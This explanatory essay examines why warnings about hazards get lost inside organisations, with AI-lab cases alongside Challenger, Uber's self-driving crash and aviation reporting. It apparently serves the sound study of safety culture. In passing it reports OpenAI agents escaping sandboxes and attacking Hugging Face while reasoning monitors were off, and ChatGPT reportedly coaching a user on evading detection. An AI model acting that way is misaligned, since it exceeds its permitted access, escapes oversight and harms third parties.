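In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed, so current staff were unlikely to hear about it from them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign the promise, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. It said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so, and it released most former employees from the promise.

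In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because these mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not illegal. They asked the companies to give up such agreements, to let staff report concerns anonymously to boards, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

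OpenAI has since dropped the terms, and laws such as California's SB 53 now protect some staff who report certain dangers. But a similar dispute broke out at Google DeepMind in October 2026, after two researchers in Britain resigned over the company's military work. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, published a clause from a confidentiality agreement he signed in 2024, which he said barred him from ever criticising Google. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, drawing partly on *The Washington Post*, reports that dozens of staff joined an internal discussion of the clause.

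Google told staff on October 30 that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A few days later it said new contracts would no longer restrict what people say after leaving, but it has not changed existing ones. It also said staff can take concerns to senior leaders through dedicated internal channels.

British law cancels any contract term that would stop a worker from making a legally protected disclosure. One employee doubted that Google could enforce the clause, but thought it would intimidate people anyway. That seems right, because an engineer would need a lawyer to find out which criticisms the law protects, while keeping quiet takes no effort. A later executive could withdraw Google's assurance to departing employees, so it helps less than a new contract would.

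### The OpenAI firings of October 2026

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside researchers from METR who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI had told him, only orally and without details, that the reason was how he communicated with METR (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni said that the company objected to how much he talked to outside safety organisations. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by supporters of AI whistleblowers, Wang said that she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had made accessible to her, and had reported it within minutes.

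OpenAI replied that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company as saying that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, and that the investigation had found more than the researchers' public letter described. OpenAI did not say what else it had found.

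Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the firings could silence other staff even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports the researchers' warning that communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement at the company. Wang told remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next, which may itself have frightened some of them. OpenAI said that it generally keeps individual employment matters private. This policy is normal and often fair, but it leaves colleagues to guess why someone was fired, much as they do about the missed promotion in Morrison and Milliken's account.

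In a similar case in January, OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues, who are campaigning for stronger protection. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denies the accusation. An employee who hears of both cases can't know whether objecting was dangerous, but can see that it didn't protect the people who objected.

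### Can responsible employees make up an irresponsible company?

A company might take a risk that almost everyone working there opposes. Suppose 100 engineers all think a planned training run is too dangerous, and the company can replace up to ten of them without missing its date. An engineer who refuses alone loses their job without delaying the run. If eleven refuse together, the company has to negotiate. Each engineer would join ten others in refusing but expects to be alone, so nobody refuses and the run goes ahead.

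These engineers hold back because they think others probably won't join them, whereas players in the volunteer's dilemma hold back because they hope someone else will act. The engineers therefore need to find out how many of them agree, and naming one person who must act would not help.

Employees find it harder to recognise and report a hazard when each of them knows only part of it. One engineer may know that agents have escaped a sandbox before, another that the monitors are off for this run, and a third that the run starts on Monday. None of them knows enough to be alarmed. Companies have good reasons to restrict information, such as protecting trade secrets, so this can happen without anyone intending it.

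Hiring can also reduce dissent over time. People who are very worried about a laboratory may not apply to it, and employees who become worried may leave. The laboratory then replaces them with people who are more comfortable with the work.

The argument is strongest when an employee refuses to do something and much weaker when they report a fact. If a tester tells a manager that a sandbox is open to the internet, the manager still knows this after replacing the tester. A single report can therefore achieve something that a single refusal can't, if the person who receives it is willing to act. Staff who see both as equally hopeless may keep quiet about hazards that a manager would happily have fixed.

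It also assumes that staff are easy to replace, which is often false of experienced AI researchers. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that laboratories fear that their staff will conclude they work for the bad guys, because this would make it harder to keep and recruit people. Wiblin is urging staff to object, so he has a reason to stress their power, but events partly support him. Kokotajlo's refusal led OpenAI to change its terms for everyone, though probably only because the press took up the story.

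Staff have also acted together on a large scale. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within a week. They were supporting their boss, and many would have lost a lot of money in shares if the company had collapsed. The episode shows how much power staff have when they agree, but they might not organise as readily against their own financial interests.

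The premise that nearly everyone objects may also be wrong. Some employees think their laboratory takes risks, but believe a less careful rival would take its place if it stopped. Others treat the work as a job and have no strong opinion. These people aren't waiting for colleagues to join them, so learning what everyone thinks wouldn't lead them to act.

### What staff said in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to The Irish Times, one employee wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," and another wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public. The newspaper's article draws on accounts from a dozen employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, who described similar conversations in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners.

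Much of this talk seems to have stayed among colleagues, but six of the employees said that some staff were urging top executives to pause development. Altman told a staff meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

The concerns these staff discussed also differ from a report of a particular hazard. "We are moving too fast" is a judgement about the whole industry, not a fault an engineer can fix, such as a hole in a sandbox. It may also be safer to say. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, wrote publicly that he saw a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slower pace that week. An employee who described an undisclosed fault in an unreleased model would be revealing confidential information and would have much less protection. Staff at a laboratory can therefore argue openly about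 extinction while a specific fault, such as an open network connection, goes unreported.

Coxon's resignation let people see that others agreed with them. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the *Times* that many had kept quiet because they were afraid of seeming too extreme. Milliken and colleagues found the same fear of being seen in a bad light. That fear weakens once many people are saying the same thing. Some former and current staff have since tried to organise. One group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, wants to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments.

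*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported on November 24 that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer believed their companies' unreleased models could be released safely. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought executives did not understand how severe the risks were.

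An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither spokesperson addressed whether staff feel able to raise concerns.

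The two articles are good evidence that some people inside the laboratories have such worries, but they don't establish how common those worries are. Worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones, and two dozen people are a small part of companies that employ thousands. Readers also can't check what unnamed sources say or know what else they want from the dispute. More importantly for this section, the published accounts seldom make clear whether a source had first told a manager about a specific hazard. If executives seem out of touch, their staff may have kept quiet, or may have told them and failed to persuade them.

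A survey of whole laboratories could avoid some of these problems if it asked staff whether they know where to report a hazard, whether they trust that channel, and what happened the last time they used it. Even then, employees might hold back. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Levin, 2026) compared the ratings that employees at a consulting firm gave in a questionnaire with what they told an AI interviewer in the same session. In 20 to 41 percent of the 44 sessions, depending on the threshold for a favourable rating, the employee gave a favourable rating but later voiced a substantial concern. A laboratory that relied on ratings alone could miss similar concerns.

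## Why do warnings stop after someone has raised them?

When an employee speaks up, the warning reaches the fifth of the six steps, where the person who hears it has to act or pass it on. Warnings that stop here usually seem to do so because the recipient follows a local rule or habit that looks reasonable. Few seem to be suppressed deliberately. The hazard may not fit a category or reach a threshold, or a release date may leave no time to deal with it. The recipient may also demand proof of danger that nobody could have yet, or pass the warning on in milder words than they heard.

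### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for calling the police

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier but had not called the police. Anonymous sources told *The Wall Street Journal* that in June 2025 an automated system flagged posts in which she described gun violence to the chatbot, and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*.

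OpenAI's rule was to alert police only when a user's activity pointed to "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The company decided that the shooter's activity did not meet this threshold. It may have applied the rule correctly, since an attack eight months away is not imminent. But under such a rule, the company does not report people who are dangerous but not yet ready to act.

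The ban also had a downside, because Van Rootselaar opened a second account that OpenAI's system for catching repeat offenders missed. The company found that account only after police had named her.

It is hard to know whether a call in June would have saved anyone. Police had already visited her family's home several times over mental health concerns. An officer who knew about both the visits and the chats might have investigated the household more closely, or might have found no grounds to act.

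### The privacy case for a high threshold

OpenAI says it avoids reporting people too readily because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns. Another reason for caution is that few people who write about violence go on to commit it. Some are writing crime fiction with a chatbot, and others are describing dark thoughts they would never act on. A low threshold for reporting would therefore send police to the homes of many harmless people. Some of those people would be in a mental health crisis, when a visit from armed police can be dangerous. Others would stop confiding in the chatbot, including some whom it might have steered towards help.

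Under California law, even a psychotherapist is generally liable for failing to protect a victim only if the patient made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person. A therapist has also met the patient, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had only text to judge from.

These are good reasons to require credible evidence of danger, but weaker reasons to require that the danger be imminent. If somebody credibly plans an attack for next winter, there is time for a careful response that doesn't start with sending police to their home. The privacy argument also applies mainly to telling the police. It is a weak reason for OpenAI to avoid asking, for instance, an expert on violence for a second opinion.

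### What changed after the shooting

Later that February, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Canadian ministers that the company had made its threshold for referring accounts to the police "more flexible". An account can now meet the threshold even if the user never mentions the target, means or timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new threshold OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account to the police, as Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports. Mental health and behavioural professionals now help review difficult cases, and OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, replied that he had "not yet seen a detailed plan", according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

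O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had improved its criteria "several months ago". Her letter came less than three weeks after the shooting, so by her account the company had loosened the rule before the shooting. Either OpenAI did not recheck the accounts it had banned under the old rule, or it did and missed this one. Rechecking old cases also intrudes on people's privacy and takes staff time. But a company that lowers a threshold is conceding that it may have wrongly dismissed some warnings, and it could keep the work manageable by starting with the cases that came closest to the old threshold.

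British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that it failed to warn the police. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) adds the claim that OpenAI never delivered the reforms it promised. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable.

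Much of what would explain the June 2025 decision is still private. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to hand over information about its policies and its chatbot's exchanges with the attacker, and in October the company asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The public doesn't know who made the final decision, or how many of the dozen employees disagreed with it.

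The magazine *Mother Jones* has published some of the chats and reports that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on how to avoid being flagged (summarised in CityNews, *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’*, 2026). If so, OpenAI's product was helping a user to stay below the company's threshold. The staff could not have considered any chats from after the ban in their debate.

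### The emails to OpenAI's executives

The New York Times reported on September 29 (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, 2026) that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to the full article, which DT Next republished, they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures in response.

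In the *Times*'s account of their reply, the executives answered a concern about danger by citing the schedule, and did not dispute that the monitoring was poor. A schedule can outweigh a warning because a late release has definite consequences on a known day, while the accident that better monitoring would prevent may never happen. A manager who weighs the two afresh each time can choose the schedule every time, and eventually the company has run a year of tests without better monitoring.

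Kroll and colleagues describe a common pattern in disasters, in which problems delay a project and the organisation makes up the time by cutting safety margins. At Chernobyl, operators put off a safety test for many hours so that the plant could keep supplying power to factories with end-of-quarter quotas to meet. The delay created a hazardous condition that the late shift did not recognise.

The emails are relevant to OpenAI's defence that its warning signs look clear only in hindsight. The monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on the July tests. If the employees were writing about tests like those, executives had written notice of a gap that turned out to matter a great deal. The article does not establish that the employees meant such tests. It dates the emails only to "months before" and does not name the executives or the models.

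The sourcing has other limits. Reporters saw the messages, which makes the story stronger than one based on memory, but readers can't check what else was in them. The employees were anonymous because they didn't have permission to talk. The *Times* also discloses in the article that it is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which is a reason to want a second source, though not evidence that the story is wrong.

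OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He said it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing, and he acknowledged "a need to move faster". None of the remarks attributed to him addresses the emails.

Companies can change release dates, however. The day before the article came out, OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked outside organisations and the company had paused some training, so the researchers no longer had to persuade anyone that an escape could happen.

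### How OpenAI received outside researchers

Outsiders who reported flaws to OpenAI described similar receptions to the *Times*. On July 25, researchers at the security company Hacktron used Anthropic's models to get into some OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, then told OpenAI how they had done it. They say the company objected to their approach. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

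OpenAI's response was cold but quick. The company dealt with the problem within 14 hours, faster than the maker of the forum software involved, according to Punto Informatico's *Ricercatori hanno usato Claude per colpire OpenAI*. Stuckey's team had learned only five days earlier that OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, which may have made the team more irritable.

The scope of the reward programme is another example of a category that doesn't match the hazard. The payment covered only the flaw in OpenAI's login system, because the forum through which the researchers got in was formally outside the programme (InfoCity, *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic*, 2026). An intruder would have used both flaws, whether or not they were in scope. Researchers who are paid only for certain flaws have less reason to look for others.

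The Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, had trouble in September getting OpenAI to act on a bug it had found. The bug could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, who works at the foundation, said the report stalled in OpenAI's official programme. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who were all responsive. OpenAI then fixed the bug and paid the foundation $500.

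Pusateri said that OpenAI took immediate action on flaws that independent researchers reported. That fits the Hacktron repair but not Wardle's account. Wardle faced a delay even though the people who could act were willing to, because the official route didn't reach them. A researcher without friends at OpenAI might have waited much longer. Still, journalists selected these two cases for a critical article, and every large reward programme has to sort useful reports from many worthless ones.

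### Challenger: who has to prove what?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings called O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas burned through. Cold makes rubber stiff and slow to seal a gap.

The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. The forecast was far colder. On a conference call, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the engineers' evidence. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately, then overruled their engineers and recommended launching. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so a vice-president in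 Utah signed it.

NASA's reviews normally required a contractor to show that its equipment was safe to fly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that on this call it was "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was not safe. He couldn't prove it, and when NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he didn't have the data to do so.

Neither side could prove its case, so the outcome depended on which side had the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence puts the chance of disaster at one in ten. With the same facts and equally competent engineers, NASA would delay the launch if it required proof of safety and go ahead if it required proof of danger.

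Better evidence did exist. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of 20 flights at 66°F or above. The engineers had looked mainly at flights with damage, which made the link with temperature much harder to see. They had only a few hours to make their argument, which left little time to look for the proof demanded of them.

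### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the decision to launch had less to do with the evening before the flight than with the preceding years. The original design did not allow for any hot-gas damage to the O-rings. When engineers found such damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they studied it, concluded that the joint had enough safety margin, and recorded the risk as acceptable. The next flights came back safely. When worse damage appeared, they repeated the process and accepted that too. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By 1985, NASA and Thiokol expected to find damage that had once surprised and alarmed them.

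This could happen without anyone being reckless, because each step looked small. At each decision, people compared the latest damage with what engineers had already accepted, not with the original design.

Safe flights were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight, after 24 safe ones. Even if every launch had carried a one in 25 chance of disaster, there would have been a 38 percent chance of 24 safe flights in a row (0.96²⁴). People who have watched something go right 24 times tend to be much more confident than this evidence justifies.

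Thiokol had repeatedly told NASA that the joint was an acceptable risk, but on the conference call the night before the launch, it argued the opposite. Vaughan argues that the managers at Marshall believed they were holding a new and surprising claim to NASA's usual standard of evidence, and were not knowingly gambling with lives. Kroll and colleagues put more weight on pressure. Citing McDonald's memoir, they write that pressures at both NASA and Thiokol stopped the engineers' warnings from controlling the decision. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a manager under pressure has every reason to find the usual standard persuasive. But they lead to different remedies, because if Vaughan is right, replacing the managers with more scrupulous people would have changed little.

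AI laboratories have the conditions for the same process. If OpenAI staff repeatedly saw improvised message boards do no harm, they may have stopped thinking of them as a breach. The comparison is limited, because nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI reviewed these boards and formally accepted them, as NASA did with O-ring damage. An investigator could look for formal acceptance by checking whether a laboratory relaxed a written limit after a model had crossed it.

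### How bad news gets milder on its way up

Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure keeps people from knowing things, even when nobody is hiding them. Engineers specialise, so few people outside a team can judge its work. Each level of management gets a shorter summary than the level below it, and the summary often leaves out doubts. Senior officials then rely on the signatures of people who have themselves relied on earlier signatures.

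Thiokol's objection went no higher than the managers at Marshall. They considered the matter settled once Thiokol had changed its recommendation, so they did not mention the dispute to the officials who made the final decision to launch. The commission found that those officials did not know about the engineers' initial advice.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100 flights, while management put it at about one in 100,000.

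A warning can weaken as people pass it on, even if nobody lies. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model will escape its sandbox. Each of the four people who pass this on makes it sound a quarter less likely, perhaps to avoid seeming alarmist or because a fix is on the way. The executive at the end of the chain hears about 6 percent (20 × 0.75⁴). The numbers are invented, but psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are reluctant to deliver bad news, even when it isn't their fault.

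Leaders can make this worse by showing what they want to hear. Kroll and colleagues recall that a chief operating officer of Meta named her conference room "Only Good News". They also cite testimony from Frances Haugen, a former employee, that the company systematically ignored its researchers' findings on how Instagram affected teenage girls' mental health. They write that AI companies can send research on harms through lawyers and public relations staff, who recast a risk to the public as a risk to the firm's reputation. They offer this as a pattern to look for and don't measure how common it is. But this kind of softening would be particularly damaging, because a company can remove a risk to its reputation by withholding the research.

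### Uber's self-driving cars

On March 13, 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving operation, emailed executives and lawyers about the company's test cars. He wrote that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February, and that "we shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles". He thought some of the operators, who sat behind the wheel to take over when necessary, were poorly trained. He also described a car that had driven along a pavement. When he asked about it, colleagues told him such things happened all the time. He recommended cutting the number of cars by 85 percent and putting two people in each. The news site The Information reported on the email that December.

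Five days after the email, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside marked crossings. The operator was looking at her phone, and she was alone in the car because Uber had stopped using a second operator some months earlier.

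The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, which had led the company to assess risks and supervise operators poorly. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no manager dedicated to assessing risks. It could have reviewed video to see whether operators were watching the road, but it rarely did.

Those findings help explain the obstacles Miller faced. He could email important people, but nobody at Uber was responsible for turning his email into an investigation. The colleagues who told him such things happened all the time had come to regard a car on a pavement as ordinary, much as NASA's engineers had come to regard damaged O-rings.

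Uber could not have reformed its testing in the five days between Miller's warning and the crash, but it could have taken cars off the road. It suspended all its tests as soon as the crash became public, and later went back to having two people in each car, as Miller had suggested.

Miller's figures may also make the software look worse than it was. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents in about 18 months of automated driving, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Miller may also have counted smaller scrapes and incidents in cars under human control.

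Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence in 2023. They did not charge Uber. Kroll and colleagues use the case as an example of a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a larger system's failure. If investigators look only at that person, they may never ask who had been warned.

### Organisations without a single route upwards

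Some companies have no agreed place to send a warning. Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, studied how a multinational with more than 50 largely independent business units managed the risks of its AI systems. They found that the company often had no single path for escalating concerns about high-risk projects. A unit might deal with an incident itself without telling the rest of the organisation, and units shared lessons inconsistently, if at all.

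The company had developed more than half of its AI systems jointly at group level, so a unit that found a fault in a shared system and fixed only its own copy would leave the others exposed. Each unit could have an excellent record of responding to problems while the same problem recurred in one unit after another.

The researchers relied on interviews, written answers and documents, and did not inspect the AI systems. The retail and hospitality company they studied used AI for tasks such as recommending products and forecasting sales. Five of the nine authors work for the luxury goods group LVMH. So the study shows how escalation can fail in a decentralised firm, but provides no direct evidence about AI laboratories. OpenAI is much less decentralised, yet researchers and security staff there each saw only part of what the agents were doing. OpenAI has since said that it is centralising its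 incident response.

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues warn that sending every decision through one central board creates a bottleneck. They prefer to let units handle their own risks, as long as the centre can see what is happening and units have a simple way to report incidents, near misses and odd model behaviour to it.

### What separates a sound filter from a blocking one?

A laboratory whose staff notice hundreds of oddities a month has to filter them, because a chief executive who received them all would soon stop reading them. The staff who screen warnings often understand them better than the executives do. Filters' successes are also rarely recorded, because nobody investigates a warning that a manager rightly set aside, so cases chosen because people died will make any filter look worse than it is.

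An organisation can reasonably filter warnings by how bad the harm could be and how easy it would be to find out more. The two OpenAI employees were worried about monitoring, which a company can often add without abandoning a test. The responders who let the June 27 run continue could have examined the server without stopping the run. When the possible harm is serious and a check is easy, uncertainty about a warning is a reason to do the check before closing the ticket.

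Recording disagreement also helps. If NASA's rules had required Marshall to report that Thiokol's engineers had objected and been overruled, the launch officials could have asked why. A manager who rejects a warning can write down the reason, sign it and send it to the person who raised the warning. That takes minutes, and it makes "we have a deadline" harder to give as a reason. If the company keeps the rejected warnings, it can check a sample to see how often it wrongly rejects them. It can also reopen borderline cases when it changes a threshold, as OpenAI could have done with the accounts it had banned.

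Companies sometimes appoint an official critic. Kroll and colleagues report that in experiments on teams, an assigned devil's advocate had limited effect when the others could tell that the dissent wasn't genuine. They argue that dissenters need protection and real influence over decisions, and that it matters most whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat a given concern as decisive.

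Large internet companies already do this for service failures. If a team promises its service will work 99.9 percent of the time, it has an "error budget" of about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Once the team has used up the budget, it stops launching new features until the service is reliable again. Engineers don't have to argue for each delay, because their managers accepted the rule before they knew which launch it would delay. Leaders can usually override the rule, but Kroll and colleagues note that doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

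A laboratory could adopt a similar rule for tests, such as stopping all sandbox runs after one confirmed escape until somebody outside the team has found the cause. This rule would be harder to sustain than an error budget. A company can measure its downtime to the minute, but it only learns of escapes that someone detects. Downtime also drives away customers, so managers have a selfish reason to keep to the error budget. That reason is weaker when an escaped agent would mostly harm others, and Kroll and colleagues conclude that the commitment then has to come from outside, for instance through regulation.

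## Which internal reporting arrangements bring hazards to light?

A company that wants to hear about hazards must decide who may report them, who receives the reports, what protects the people who report them, who must respond and by when, and who may stop the work. Airlines and hospitals have decades of experience with these decisions. AI companies' rules are only a few years old, and there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

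### The five choices

1. Who may report. Some channels are open only to employees, others also to contractors and former staff. Teams set informal limits too. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, describe a team that usually left a designer out of its discussions of hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title".
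2. Who receives the report. A line manager understands the work but may also have to meet its deadline. A compliance officer has no deadline to protect but may not understand the hazard.
3. What protects the reporter. An anonymous channel hides the reporter's name from everyone. In a confidential one, only the recipient knows the name and can go back with questions. A company can also promise not to punish people for reporting, or for honest mistakes that they report.
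4. Who must answer, and by when. If nobody has to reply, a report can wait in a queue until it no longer matters, and the person who made it learns not to bother next time.
5. Who may stop the work. Someone who understands a warning may lack the power to act on it. In the experiment on teams of AI agents, the safety lead could change anybody's code.

The first three choices mostly affect whether people speak up, and the last two affect whether anything happens when they do.

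### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance and chart allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

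The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responded in 1975 with a programme that offered leniency to pilots who reported their mistakes. Many pilots distrusted it because the FAA received the reports and could also suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA gave the job of receiving reports to NASA, which knew a lot about aviation and had no power to punish pilots.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts, many of them former pilots or controllers, read the report and can phone the reporter with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details from the report and send the strip back as dated proof of filing. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

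The proof of filing is valuable because the FAA will not fine a reporter or suspend their licence for breaking a rule if they meet four conditions:

- They broke the rule by accident, not on purpose.
- The event did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found them in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- They sent the report within ten days of the event, or of the date when they learned of it or should have.

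The immunity is limited, since the FAA can still investigate and put the violation on record. NASA also passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

Filing therefore gives a pilot something like free insurance, which helps explain why the system receives more than 100,000 reports a year and has collected over two million since 1976. The same incentive skews what people report, because a pilot who strayed from an assigned altitude and knows that a controller saw it has more to gain from filing than one whose mistake nobody noticed.

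NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard. When its analysts spot one, such as a confusing chart, they alert the FAA, the airport or the manufacturer, and NASA has published examples in which the recipient corrected the fault. The evidence that the reporting system made flying safer overall is much weaker. Fatal airline accidents became far rarer in the decades after 1976, but cockpit warning systems, engines and crew training improved over the same period. NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how common a hazard is.

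The system's designers answered the first three questions carefully and left the last two to other people. The FAA and the airlines can ground an aircraft, but NASA's analysts cannot. A laboratory that copied only the confidential form could collect many warnings and still fail at the fifth step, acting on them. The "Right to Warn" letter proposed that staff be able to report to an independent body, which would be closer to NASA's role.

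### Just culture

The FAA's conditions are an example of what safety specialists call a just culture. The psychologist James Reason, who popularised the idea in the 1990s, argued that people hide their errors if managers punish every error. But he thought staff would lose respect for a system that forgave even recklessness. A just culture therefore protects people who make honest errors but still punishes those who knowingly take unjustified risks.

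Suppose a tester runs a hacking exercise on a machine that should be offline but isn't. Under a scheme that the engineer David Marx proposed for hospitals in 2001, the manager's response would depend on how this happened. If the tester misread a confusing setting, the manager should console them and fix the setting. If they skipped the network check because the whole team does, the manager should coach them and find out why the habit arose. If they knew the machine was online and ran the exercise anyway to save an afternoon, the manager should discipline them. James Reason suggested asking whether a colleague with the same training might well have done the same. If so, punishing the individual probably won't prevent a repeat.

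Evidence from Denmark suggests that people report more incidents when they are protected from punishment. A 2001 law let the country's air traffic controllers report incidents confidentially and without punishment, except in cases such as gross negligence. The Danish air traffic service said it received 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so the increase can't be attributed to immunity alone.

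A just culture also depends on who decides what counts as reckless. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued that this matters more than the exact definition, because the same act can look like a slip to a colleague and like negligence to a prosecutor. Staff who expect their employer to decide in its own favour will keep quiet, whatever protection it has promised.

AI companies have mostly promised not to punish people for reporting. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, but it doesn't promise leniency to employees who report their own mistakes. Its examples of misconduct include improper access to systems and mishandling of restricted data. A tester who accidentally caused a leak could therefore still be punished for the leak, though not for reporting it. In Jasmine Wang's account of her firing, she accidentally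 opened an executive's email and promptly reported it. That would be a clear case for protection, but OpenAI says there was more to it.

### How much do reporting systems miss?

Even a long-established reporting system can miss most of the events it is meant to record. In January 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published a study of harm to hospital patients. Doctors had reviewed the records of a sample of Medicare patients and identified nearly 300 events in which care had harmed someone. All the hospitals had an internal reporting system, but when investigators asked them which of these events staff had reported, the total was only about 14 percent.

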